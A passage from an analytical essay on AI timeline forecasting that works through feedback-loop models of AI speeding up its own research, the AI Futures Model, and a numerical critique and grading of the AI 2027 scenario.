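| −0.1 | Never; the pace halves after ten doublings | Never; the pace halves after ten doublings |

Halving the exponent doubles the wait, and the exponent is a small difference between two poorly known numbers. If λ is 1 and α is 0.5, the exponent is +0.1 when β is 0.4 and −0.1 when β is 0.6, and nobody knows β precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

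The model also leaves out the period when people still do much of the research. During that period, doubling A doesn't double total labour, so the loop is weaker than in the formula. It gets stronger as AI takes over more of the work.

### How far labour can replace experiments

The formula for research input is a Cobb-Douglas function, the same kind that Kwa used for code and other work. It assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, so a company with enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. The next table shows how the pace of research changes if labour grows and experiment compute doesn't, assuming a labour share of one half and λ equal to 1.

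| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the pace | 2.0 times the pace |
| 1 | 3.2 times the pace | 10 times the pace |
| 2 | 4.3 times the pace | 30 times the pace |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 0.5, adding labour alone can at most double the pace of research, and the intelligence explosion stalls almost at once. If it is 2, a shortage of chips hardly slows research. This elasticity may be the most important unknown in the subject. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of each input or, more cheaply, ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice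 the computing power, or both.

The evidence about labour's share is slightly better. A company that got more research from a dollar of chips than from a dollar of salary would move money into chips until the two were equal, so we should be able to roughly infer from its spending how much each input matters. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. That would make α closer to a third than a half, and the loop weaker.

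However, better researchers also get more out of each experiment. If AI develops enough research taste to choose experiments that are four times as valuable, the effect is a bit like having four times as many chips. A model that counts only hours of labour leaves out this gain.

### The September estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether today's loop sustains itself. The condition λα > β is the same as (λ/β) × α > 1, and they use a version of it that is easier to measure:

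return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

The return to research, λ/β, equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input when progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, which makes the return 1. Judging by past data on model training, multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.72) adds about 6.5 points to the ECI, and multiplying it by ten adds about 15. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

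They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived. The product is then 9% × 6.5, or about 0.6, well short of 1. They add that the 9% figure has been rising lately and that self-sustaining acceleration remains possible in the near future.

The 15% threshold is itself uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year:

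- At 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%.
- At 10-fold a year, it falls to about 7%, and the loop already sustains itself. But 10-fold is hard to reconcile with the other inputs. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year and each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, better algorithms would account for all of the progress, and training compute, which has been growing four- to fivefold a year, for none of it. Lowering the number of points per tenfold increase to fit both puts the threshold at about 12%.
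- Research input may also be growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If such use made up 5% of research spending and kept growing at that rate, the threshold would be about 21%.

Eth and Davidson (2025) make the most prominent argument on the other side in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They find that software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which suggests that progress would accelerate once AI replaced those researchers. They treat limited computing power as a separate obstacle.

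The two results conflict less than they seem to. Eth and Davidson consider a future AI that has automated all of AI development, while the 9% figure applies to AI that still assists people. Both could be right if the feedback loop is too weak now but becomes strong enough later.

Cunningham and colleagues also provide numbers for that later stage. They treat AI labour as the number of copies multiplied by a measure of quality, and older studies suggest that the quality gain from doubling software efficiency is equivalent to having between two and nearly four times as many copies. With a return to research of 1, the loop becomes self-sustaining at the high end of that range once AI labour accounts for just over half of research spending, while at the low end even 100% isn't quite enough. The older studies used different tasks and earlier models, so they are a weak basis for ruling out either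 result.

### Growth spurts and narrow skills

Even a self-sustaining loop can stop. Suppose an AI is very good at optimizing kernels, the low-level programs that run on chips. If kernels currently use 50% of what the chips can do, the AI can at most double their efficiency, however capable it is. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow again, unless the AI also got better at something with more room to improve, such as designing new architectures. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so a spurt in that kind of work could look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

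AI that speeds up its own development could also become very good at improving AI while remaining mediocre at most other things, because this feedback loop requires only the skills used in AI research. Executive work requires many other skills. If those skills depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, AI research could accelerate for years without automating management.

### Cotra's inference from a doubled pace

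METR's report on Anthropic gave modellers an observed acceleration to explain. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses it to infer how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. She took no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report.

Training compute grew no faster than before, so all of the extra progress must have come from algorithms, the other part of effective compute. If algorithms used to supply half of progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

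Cotra then assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore speed up by a factor of four to nine to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

She also accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Several months of faster progress have used up easy improvements sooner than usual, while the human workforce has kept growing at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that uplift must now be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less. She compares this to every researcher having ten days for every one that passes in the rest of the world, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

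All these steps depend on assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal:

- AI caused the acceleration. With the AI-attributable figure of 1.7 in place of 2, algorithms improve only 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast, and the uplift before diminishing returns is four to six.
- Labour and experiments matter equally. If labour's share is a third, as the salary estimate suggests, the uplift is the cube of the algorithmic speed-up, or 8 to 27.
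- Labour can stand in for chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, algorithms could never improve 2.5 times as fast, whatever the uplift. If METR is right, either the elasticity is higher than that or AI has also made experiments more productive.
- Diminishing returns are mild. With λ and β both equal to 1, which fits the return to research that Cunningham and colleagues use, three months at 2.5 times the old pace would already require an uplift of 14, and six months would require about 32.

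Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is weak evidence, because staff probably exaggerate and different but reasonable assumptions would have given her anything from 4 to 30.

### Kwa's argument from code

Kwa reasoned in the opposite direction, starting from researchers' output. He inferred an uplift of about 2.5 from the eightfold increase in merged code in the second quarter of 2026. Running Cotra's first two steps forwards from an uplift of 2.5 gives algorithmic progress 1.6 times as fast as before and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. The overall figure is at or just above the top of the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected for this year.

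Both estimates can be right only if uplift roughly quadrupled between the spring and October. According to The Indian Express, the uplift reported by staff only doubled between Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, and the newest internal model. So either Kwa's figure was too low for the spring, or Cotra's is too high for October.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift could well be too low, because he counted only AI's help with code. In his formula, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require 100 times as much code (10 squared). A tenfold uplift is therefore believable only if AI also speeds up reading, planning and interpreting results. Staff could say whether it does, which would be more informative than another guess at the overall multiplier.

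The two also disagree about how much an uplift speeds up overall progress. By Kwa's figures, an uplift of only about 3.5 would double the overall pace. He applies labour's exponent to overall progress in one step, while Cotra first separates out training compute and then accounts for diminishing returns. Her method is more careful, but each extra step adds another uncertain number.

### Whether METR's data overturn the September result

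METR found that progress had sped up while Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing. This doesn't show a self-sustaining loop, at least on the measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, because such a loop would have to keep speeding up progress without that growth.

The new figures leave the estimated strength of the loop roughly unchanged. METR's rate corresponds to about 28 index points over the past year. Over roughly the same period, the productivity multiplier that Anthropic's staff reported rose from about 2 to 12, a sixfold gain, or about 7% per point. If AI gave no help at all a year ago, the gain was twelvefold, or about 9% per point. A strength of 15% per point would have required a 50-fold rise in productivity.

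These calculations share the weaknesses of the staff surveys and the index. They also treat a gain in labour as an equal gain in research effort. Chips make up part of that effort, so the true return per point is probably even lower.

METR's data weaken one argument that AI will speed up its own development only slightly, namely that the supply of chips limits progress. If chips were a tight constraint, AI's help should have stopped mattering before progress doubled.

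The threshold affects the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) less than it affects progress afterwards. Several of the November extrapolations reach a SAR in 2027 without any further speed-up from automation. AI could automate AI research by the projected date, while chip supply and staff numbers are still growing, and progress could then slow down because the feedback loop is too weak to sustain it.

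### The AI Futures Model

Cotra's calculation describes a single moment. The AI Futures Project simulates the whole path, in three stages that use the same equations throughout.

In Stage 1, coding is automated, ending with an Automated Coder (AC). The original version started from METR's time-horizon trend and adjusted it for three factors. Growth in chips, staff and investment may slow, which would delay the AC. AI's help with research brings the AC's arrival forward, as does the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

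The AI Futures Project explains that the August 2026 version also has a setting for how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. If some tasks are much harder than most, AI may do most of the coding years before it can do all of it.

In stage 2, AI develops research taste until it matches the top human researcher and becomes a SAR. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when the AC arrives, if its taste improves quickly, or if automated coding speeds up research a lot. How much automated coding speeds up research depends on how soon the company runs short of chips for experiments.

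Stage 3 covers the period after people are no longer needed in AI research. By then extra coding hardly helps, because a shortage of chips limits experiments. The fastest runs reach what the project calls a taste-only singularity, in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the one before. For this to happen, AI's taste has to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. The minimal model has the same condition, but with the amount of labour in place of taste.

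The model's inputs include forecasts of computing power and human labour, and settings for how well each kind of progress feeds into the next. Many of these settings are uncertain, so the project runs the model thousands of times, each time drawing new values for them from ranges that the forecaster finds plausible. The model's median date for a SAR is the date by which half of the runs have produced one. With Lifland's settings from December 2025, 26% of runs went from an AC to artificial superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years.

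The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. In December, Lifland moved his median for an AC from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and because it does not model data shortages separately. He also raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an AC from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. In August, Halstead gave a 25% chance that some unmodelled delay makes the step from an AC to a TED-AI take at least six months.

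Until August, companies in the model benefited from new algorithms at once, without taking the time to train a new AI with them. Correcting this mistake made very fast takeoffs less likely. The project also used to treat today's pace of progress as the work of people alone and then add AI's help on top, which counted some of that help twice and made forecasts too early.

The model is of limited use for forecasting executive work. It simulates AI research in detail but converts the result into general ability by a rule that the project calls very rough. Its dates for TED-AI depend on that rule.

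### Keeping the runs that match the observed pace

METR's report implied an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, much higher than most runs of the model had produced for November 2026. Lifland and colleagues therefore left the model unchanged and threw out every run that didn't match this figure. In the remaining runs, the median date for a SAR was February 2027, three months after they published.

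This is earlier than July or September 2027, the dates given by extending research taste in a straight line. The remaining runs include the further speed-up from automation, and most of them start with AI that has better taste. In the median case, AI already has the taste of a median researcher at the company in September 2026.

Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This made the dates later, because most of the runs that met the first condition had a lower value in May and so had to climb more steeply to reach 1.7 by November.

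If a run had a factor of 1.1 in May, its gain over the old pace grew from 0.1 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every two months. In a run that started at 1.2, the gain grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. If both trends continued, progress would reach five times the old pace after another five months in the first run and eight in the second. The May condition removes the steepest runs. In September, Anthropic's own estimate of its acceleration was at least 1.5, according to Zvi. The slower run would be at about that level by then, although Anthropic's estimate may also count causes other than AI.

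There are reasons to distrust the February 2027 date. The filter treats 1.7 as exact, although METR's uncertainty range runs from about 1.2 to 2.6. It also assumes that the model is right and only its settings were wrong. If something missing from the model caused the acceleration, the filter will keep runs that match the acceleration for the wrong reasons. This is most likely to have happened with research taste. The runs it keeps require AI to have the taste of a typical researcher, which METR's test of AI-designed evaluations gives reason to doubt.

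Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model but reached no firm conclusion. They said only that a SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027, and didn't adopt February 2027 as their own forecast.

### Davidson's toy model

Tom Davidson's toy model, the source of one of the 2027 dates for a SAR, is simpler and leaves out the stages. Lifland and colleagues report that it reaches superintelligence in about a year. The model assumes a software-only singularity, so it shows how fast one might go but is not evidence that one will happen.

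In the minimal model, if algorithms are now improving 2.5 times as fast as when A tripled each year, the pace becomes infinite within a year only if λα − β is at least about 0.36. At that value, each doubling of A speeds up its growth by nearly 30%. A somewhat weaker loop would be enough to reach superintelligence within a year, since that doesn't require an infinite pace. On the September estimate, however, λα − β isn't even positive. Anyone who finds a one-year takeoff likely must therefore expect the loop to become much stronger once AI replaces researchers. It might, because AI would then supply all of the labour, but no one has yet observed a company where it does.

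### Measured and guessed inputs

Only a few of these models' inputs are measured directly. The last column shows what happens if an input's true value is higher than the one used.

| Input | Value in use | Basis | If the true value is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in software efficiency | 3-fold | Measured, but poorly since 2024 | Self-sustaining loop is closer; at 10-fold, the threshold is 7% to 12% a point |
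| Yearly growth in research input | 3-fold | Staff and chips measured; AI's own use of chips mostly unknown | Loop is further away |
| ECI points per tenfold gain in efficiency | 15 | Measured for training compute; assumed the same for algorithms | Loop is closer |
| Research effort gained per ECI point | About 9% | Inferred from staff reports | Loop sustains itself at about 15% |
| Labour's share of research input | A third to a half | Inferred from spending, or assumed | Acceleration comes sooner |
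| Substitution between labour and chips | Elasticity of 1 | Assumed | Acceleration comes sooner; below 1, it hits a ceiling |
| AI-attributable acceleration, November 2026 | 1.7 | METR's judgment | SAR comes sooner |
| AI-attributable acceleration, May 2026 | 1.2 | Judgment | SAR comes later, if the November value stays the same |
| Rate at which AI's research taste improves | Slope of 2.3 to 3 | Guess, informed by early tests | SAR comes sooner and takeoff is faster |

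The best-measured inputs come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so modellers have to guess what happens as AI takes over that work. Those guesses determine whether progress in the model accelerates rapidly or tapers off.

Changing a model's structure can move the forecast date more than changing any single input. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because the new version projected that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Less than a year later, METR's report suggested that AI was already speeding up research much more than the new version had projected. The project had based its changes more on its own reasoning than on new data, and the older model may have been more accurate about this speedup.

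## Writing a scenario and drawing a date from it

A trend line gives a date for one quantity but leaves out everything else that would have to happen by then. The writer of a scenario has to decide, for each period, how many chips exist, who paid for them, where the electricity comes from, what the algorithms can do, and how companies and governments respond. This exposes forecasts that look reasonable separately but can't all come true. For example, the rules of thumb for time horizons and revenue imply that Anthropic would earn about $10 trillion a year by the time the 80% horizon reaches a working year. A plot of time horizons alone wouldn't show this revenue, which a scenario writer would have to account for by deciding who pays it.

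A curve also leaves out how people react to AI progress. If AI doubles the speed of research at one company, its rivals will try to catch up or steal the model, and officials who had ignored the company will start making demands. Some of these reactions will change the pace of research again.

### How Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up AI research, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. They started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and then repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached the end. They discarded the draft and started again many times until they had a version they found plausible.

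They weren't aiming for a particular ending. In the first one they finished, the race between companies and countries continues. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they wrote a second branch, from roughly the same premises, in which development slows down.

The story drew on around 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play company heads, governments and other actors and decide how each would respond as events unfold. This is a good way to discover that a plot depends on an important actor failing to respond. Kokotajlo and colleagues also got feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts each in AI governance and technical AI work. Separate supplements forecast computing power, the date of automated coding, the speed of the takeoff, the AI's goals and the security of the company's secrets. Readers who disagree with a number in the story can often find the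 reasoning behind it there.

These are the main stages of the story up to the point where AI takes over AI research:

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | What it can do | Algorithmic progress compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems fast; bad at even simple long tasks | 1.5 times as fast |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Runs experiments almost as well as top experts; has the research taste of a below-average OpenBrain scientist | 3 times |
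| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, in 200,000 copies | 4 times |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | Does most of the research | 25 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human, in 300,000 copies | 50 times |

The story has no chapter on automated management, but AI gradually takes over management in it. In January, every OpenBrain researcher effectively manages an AI team. By June, most of the staff can't usefully contribute, and some do harm by micromanaging. By September, the people at OpenBrain have about the same relationship with the AI as the company has with its board of directors. So inside the laboratory, research and management are automated at almost the same time.

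One reason is that OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on research problems that a thousand copies have to solve together, which gives it an easy way to practice large-scale coordination. This is a possible answer to the shortage of training signals for executive work. But coordinating a thousand copies of itself is presumably easier than managing people who want different things. The story also covers AI running an ordinary company in much less detail.

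### The precedent from 2021

Kokotajlo had already published a shorter scenario, What 2026 Looks Like, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote it one year at a time, taking each finished year as given before starting the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with predicting chain-of-thought (models that reason in writing before they answer), inference scaling (better answers from letting a model compute for longer), sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs.

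They also say that it got many things wrong. AI propaganda has been less effective than it predicted. Some progress also came earlier than predicted. The scenario had AI reach expert level at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was playing at about that level in late 2022.

This is a better record than most people had in 2021, and it is decent evidence that writing a scenario year by year can give good forecasts a few years ahead. It is weaker evidence for AI 2027. People with an interest in the method chose the list of hits after the event, and a proper test would count every prediction. The 2021 story also stops in 2026, before AI takes over its own development, so its success is little evidence for the part of AI 2027 that people argue about most.

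### Checking whether the numbers fit

AI 2027 gives enough figures for readers to check. In late 2025, OpenBrain has computing capacity equal to 2.5 million H100s (a standard AI chip of 2024). It has spent $100 billion on this capacity, which draws 2 gigawatts and could train a model with 10^28 operations in 150 days. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations per second.

| Check | Calculation | Result |
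|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 billion ÷ 2.5 million | $40,000 per H100-equivalent |
| Power | 2 gigawatts ÷ 2.5 million | 800 watts per H100-equivalent |
| Training | 10^28 operations ÷ 150 days ÷ (2.5 million × 10^15 per second) | 31% of the theoretical maximum |

The spending is reasonable for a chip plus its share of the building and the network. The power is on the low side. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself and roughly twice that with its server and cooling, so OpenBrain must be using mostly newer, more efficient chips. Large training runs often reach 30% to 40% of the theoretical maximum, so the training figure works too, but only if OpenBrain uses nearly all its chips on one model for five months. The story's website gives Agent-1 4 × 10^27 operations, which would need about 40% of the chips for that long and leave the rest for experiments and customers. (The story calls 10^28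 operations a thousand times GPT-4's training, but by its own figures it is 500 times.)

The figures for 2027 are less consistent. In August, China's main site has the equivalent of 5 million H100s, which is 60% of the country's total, and China has 10% of the world's computing power. The world total is therefore about 83 million, and OpenBrain's 20% share is about 17 million. But a note to the September chapter gives OpenBrain 100 million, more than the whole world had a month earlier. Somebody probably used a figure for the world by mistake.

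The mistake matters because the note's estimate of Agent-4's training time depends on the 100 million figure. With 100 million, a large part of OpenBrain's chips could train Agent-4 in about three weeks, but with 17 million, the same share would take 18 weeks. Agent-4, the first model in the story that is better than people at AI research, would then arrive around the end of 2027 instead of in September, unless OpenBrain found a way to train it with fewer operations.

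Even to reach 17 million, OpenBrain would have to add the equivalent of 14 million H100s in about 20 months. That would cost about $570 billion at $40,000 each, and raise its power use from 2 gigawatts to 13 at 800 watts each. In the story, the whole industry spends $400 billion a year on data centres in early 2026. OpenBrain's growth is therefore possible only if chips get much cheaper and more efficient, or if investors keep increasing their spending at an extraordinary rate. A forecaster who doubts this has reason to push back the later dates, but not the earlier ones.

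### Sets of scenarios

Other writers produce several scenarios and don't say which is most likely. The UK government's AI 2030 scenarios are five futures under three technological trajectories. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has also published five.

A set of scenarios like this is for testing plans. A ministry can ask how a proposed policy, such as a retraining programme or a licensing rule for large models, would do in each of the five futures. If the policy works in four and is harmless in the fifth, the ministry can adopt it without first settling the argument about timelines. AI 2027 is meant as a prediction, and it states explicitly that it isn't a recommendation. It follows a single path in enough detail that people can later check whether it happened, but it is a poor guide to what else might happen.

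Scenario writers choose their scenarios to differ from one another, not to be equally likely, so a reader shouldn't give each of five scenarios a 20% chance or judge the likelihood of fast progress by counting how many include it. To get a forecast from a set, she has to supply the probabilities. If she gives fast, medium and slow technological progress probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and thinks the chance of automated AI research by the end of 2030 is 70% with fast progress, 20% with medium and 2% with slow, her overall chance is 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.004, or about 31%. The scenarios help her estimate the chance of automation at each speed of progress, but she has to get the probability of each speed from somewhere else.

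### Why a plausible story is improbable

Suppose a story consists of eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. Every step looks likely, but the chance of the whole story is 0.8^8, or about 17%.

Some details are much less likely than 80%. In AI 2027, the AI ends up with one particular kind of goal. Lifland told AXRP that he recalled the team giving this a probability of maybe 10% or 20%, because an AI's exact goals are hard to predict. If one of the eight steps has a 15% chance instead of 80%, the probability of the whole story drops to about 3%.

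The date can still have more than a 3% chance of being right, because AI could automate coding on schedule with completely different goals, or without China stealing a model. If the date depends on only three of the eight steps, the chance that all three happen is 51%. A different breakthrough or a different company might also reach the milestone in time. If that happens in half of the cases where the eight-step story fails, the milestone has a 58% chance, even though the story has only a 17% chance.

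The reader has to separate the steps that the date depends on from those that just make the scenario a good story. In AI 2027, the date clearly depends on the growth of computing power and how quickly AI acquires research taste. The president's mood could affect the date only once he considers stopping the project.

### Why the likeliest steps give too early a date

Asking repeatedly what is most likely to happen next has a less obvious problem. Suppose the road to a milestone has three stages, and each has even odds of taking more or less than 12 months. As usual with such things, a stage can overrun by years but can't finish more than 12 months early. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve, has this shape. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.8, the single most likely duration is

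12 × e^(−0.8²) ≈ 6.3 months

If a writer picks the most likely duration for each of the three stages, the scenario will reach its end in 19 months. If the three durations are independent, the chance of reaching the end that soon is only about 5%.

| Estimate for all three stages | Months |
|---|---|
| Sum of the most likely durations | 19 |
| Most likely total | About 33 |
| Sum of the medians | 36 |
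| Median total | About 43 |
| Average total | 50 |

Even adding up the medians gives too early a date, because two stages that take four months each can't make up for one that takes four years. The total will probably be longer than 19 months, since all three stages would have to go unusually smoothly to finish that soon, and there are many ways for at least one to overrun.

The result depends on the stages being independent. If whatever slows one stage slows the others by the same factor, the most likely total is 19 months, though the median is 36. For AI, the delays are probably partly correlated, since a shortage of chips would delay every stage but an unexpected difficulty with research taste would delay only one.

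It isn't clear how much of this error is in AI 2027, because the team also made separate numerical forecasts for its main dates. But in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median.

### Grading the story against events

A scenario with dates can be useful even when it is wrong, because people can measure how wrong it is. Kokotajlo writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, he estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario and adjusts the remaining dates to match.

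The AI Futures Project published the first results in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimating that progress by the end of 2025 was at roughly 65% of the story's pace. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, depending on the method, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the lower, category-based estimate because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and most of its uncertainty is about how capable an AI can be built with a given amount of computing power.

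By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace. Some of the increase may come from a change in what it graded, because it dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, on which AI had done badly, and about computing power, which had mostly gone well. If the two grades are comparable and 75% is the right figure for August, events must have moved at about 87% of the story's pace between January and August to raise the average to 75%.

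After METR's report on Anthropic came out, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7 was five months ahead of AI 2027. Zvi also wrote that progress was several months ahead. A rough check gives a smaller lead. If algorithms supply about half of all progress, as AI 2027 assumes, an overall speedup of 1.7 means algorithms are now improving about 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI. In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithmic speedup rises from 2 to 3 in January 2027, only two or three months after METR finished collecting its data. Other ways of converting between the overall and algorithmic speedups make the lead somewhat longer.

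### Working out a rescaled date

In August, the AI Futures Project used a pace of 75% to move the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC) to mid-2027. Reproducing this requires knowing when the AC arrives in the story. The project's formula uses the start of 2027, which matches the July chapter's reference to OpenBrain's "automated coder from January", which must be Agent-2. The March 2027 chapter says OpenBrain has fully automated coding, but it introduces Agent-3 as a superhuman coder, which is a more demanding milestone than an AC.

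AI 2027 came out at the beginning of April 2025, or 2025.25, so the AC was 1.75 years away in the story. At 75% of the pace this takes longer:

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 = 2027.58

That is about the beginning of August 2027. Starting from March instead of January would give late October. In the story, Agent-4, which is roughly a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), arrives in September. The same formula moves its arrival to June 2028.

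The arrival date depends fairly strongly on the pace. The AC arrives in March 2027 at 90%, in October 2027 at 70%, and in early 2028 at 60%.

One could also argue for stretching only the rest of the story, and for using the recent pace instead of the average since publication. By mid-August 2026, events moving at 75% of the story's pace had reached about April 2026 in the story, a little under nine months before the AC. At the recent pace of 87%, the rest would take ten months, and the AC would arrive in mid-June 2027. The two methods differ by only six weeks here, but they would differ much more if the pace had changed more.

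Rescaling also assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project didn't believe this in its first grading, because it expected growth in training compute and staff to slow down. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for the slower growth in its own model, the project arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

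### What a single pace hides

Although progress averaged 65% of the expected pace, hardly anything was moving at close to that rate. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion for OpenBrain in the story. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than OpenBrain did. Computing power was mostly on schedule, except that no company appeared to have done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in early 2025.

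Results differ the most among the measures closest to automated coding. The table applies the project's formula to each of these measures separately, using the early-2026 grades.

| Measure | Pace compared with AI 2027 | AC if everything moved at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, against a typical run of the 2025 model with the story's dates | 104% | December 2026 |
| 80% time horizon, against the curve first published with the story | 66% | November 2027 |
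| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 19% | Mid-2034 |
| Uplift to AI research | 17% | Mid-2035 |

The first two rows come from the same measurements. The curve published in 2025 contained an error, and correcting it moves the date by almost a year. The SWE-bench figure is low because the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it rose only to 74.5%. Forecasters in a survey on AI in 2025 also guessed too high, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual score was 81%. The uplift figure is low largely because the project had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. After METR found in a trial that AI slowed programmers down, the project lowered its starting estimate, and a year of progress raised uplift only to about the level it had originally assumed for early 2025.

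The 2034 and 2035 dates are not credible. But if two of the four measures closest to the milestone give absurd answers, averaging them with revenue and chip counts doesn't make the result reliable. It mostly hides that the forecaster has to decide which measure to trust.

The November result put events five months ahead of AI 2027. If that is right, November 2026 corresponds to April 2027 in the story, when OpenBrain already has an AI that does all its coding. Yet people at Anthropic still ran the research. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That is a lot, but well short of what an AC requires. So the acceleration seems to have come before the automation that causes it in the story. Either AI that merely assists people speeds up research more than Kokotajlo and colleagues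 expected, or METR's estimate is too high. Neither explanation justifies moving every later date five months earlier.

Naam's data point the other way. His hundredfold gap between the task lengths in AI 2027 and real ones is about seven doublings, so at four months per doubling, reality is more than two years behind the story on this measure. (He grants that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected a gap between benchmarks and real work and said so at the time.)

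Some events in the story can't be graded as early or late because nothing like them has happened. In the story, China's government begins merging the country's AI companies into one effort in mid-2026 and building a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant. The AI Futures Project called this chapter "more of a miss", though it noted that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story. The first grading also found the leading American companies within about two months of each other, whereas in the story the others are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. This difference could affect later dates, because a company with a nine-month lead can keep its best model secret for months and use it only for research, as OpenBrain does, while one with a two-month lead has more reason to sell it.

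Some of the targets for the next grades are unclear, which will make those grades harder to interpret. In the story, at the end of 2026, the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is valued at $2.5 trillion, and AI speeds up software research by a factor of 1.9. But the 80% time horizon at that point is about three working weeks in the 2025 model and about a year in the newer one. An AI that reached three months would be well ahead of the first target and well behind the second. In early 2026, the project thought that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be very confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

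### Whether vivid detail persuades too much

Critics of narrative forecasts argue that detail makes a story more convincing but less likely, and there is good experimental evidence for this. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the forecasters rated them about three times as likely. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine by providing a reason for it.

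AI 2027 supplies many reasons. It has named models, spies, approval ratings and a worried president, and the team had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite it to be engaging. The charge is fair about the dates. A reader who has followed OpenBrain month by month will probably remember 2027 better than a note about medians, and the note came more than seven months after publication. The story also gives only one set of numbers, so it doesn't show how wide the uncertainty is.

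Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that vague claims about the future are worse, because nobody can check them. They call predicting the effects of superhuman AI impossible, like predicting how a third world war would go, but note that the US military still games out a conflict over Taiwan. Writing out the whole picture helped them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. They made concrete predictions and invited critics to publish their own so that people could see years later who was right. They planned to award thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios.

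The grading supports this reply. Without a detailed story, nobody could have found that revenue was ahead of the story while China's government was behind it, or that acceleration came before full automation. But the reply defends writing scenarios and publishing the grades together, and most people who read the story in 2025 will not have read the grades. It also works better for the early chapters. A prediction about revenue in December 2025 is easy to check, but the chapters that make the story frightening, in which AI improves itself fifty times as fast as people could, have not been tested.

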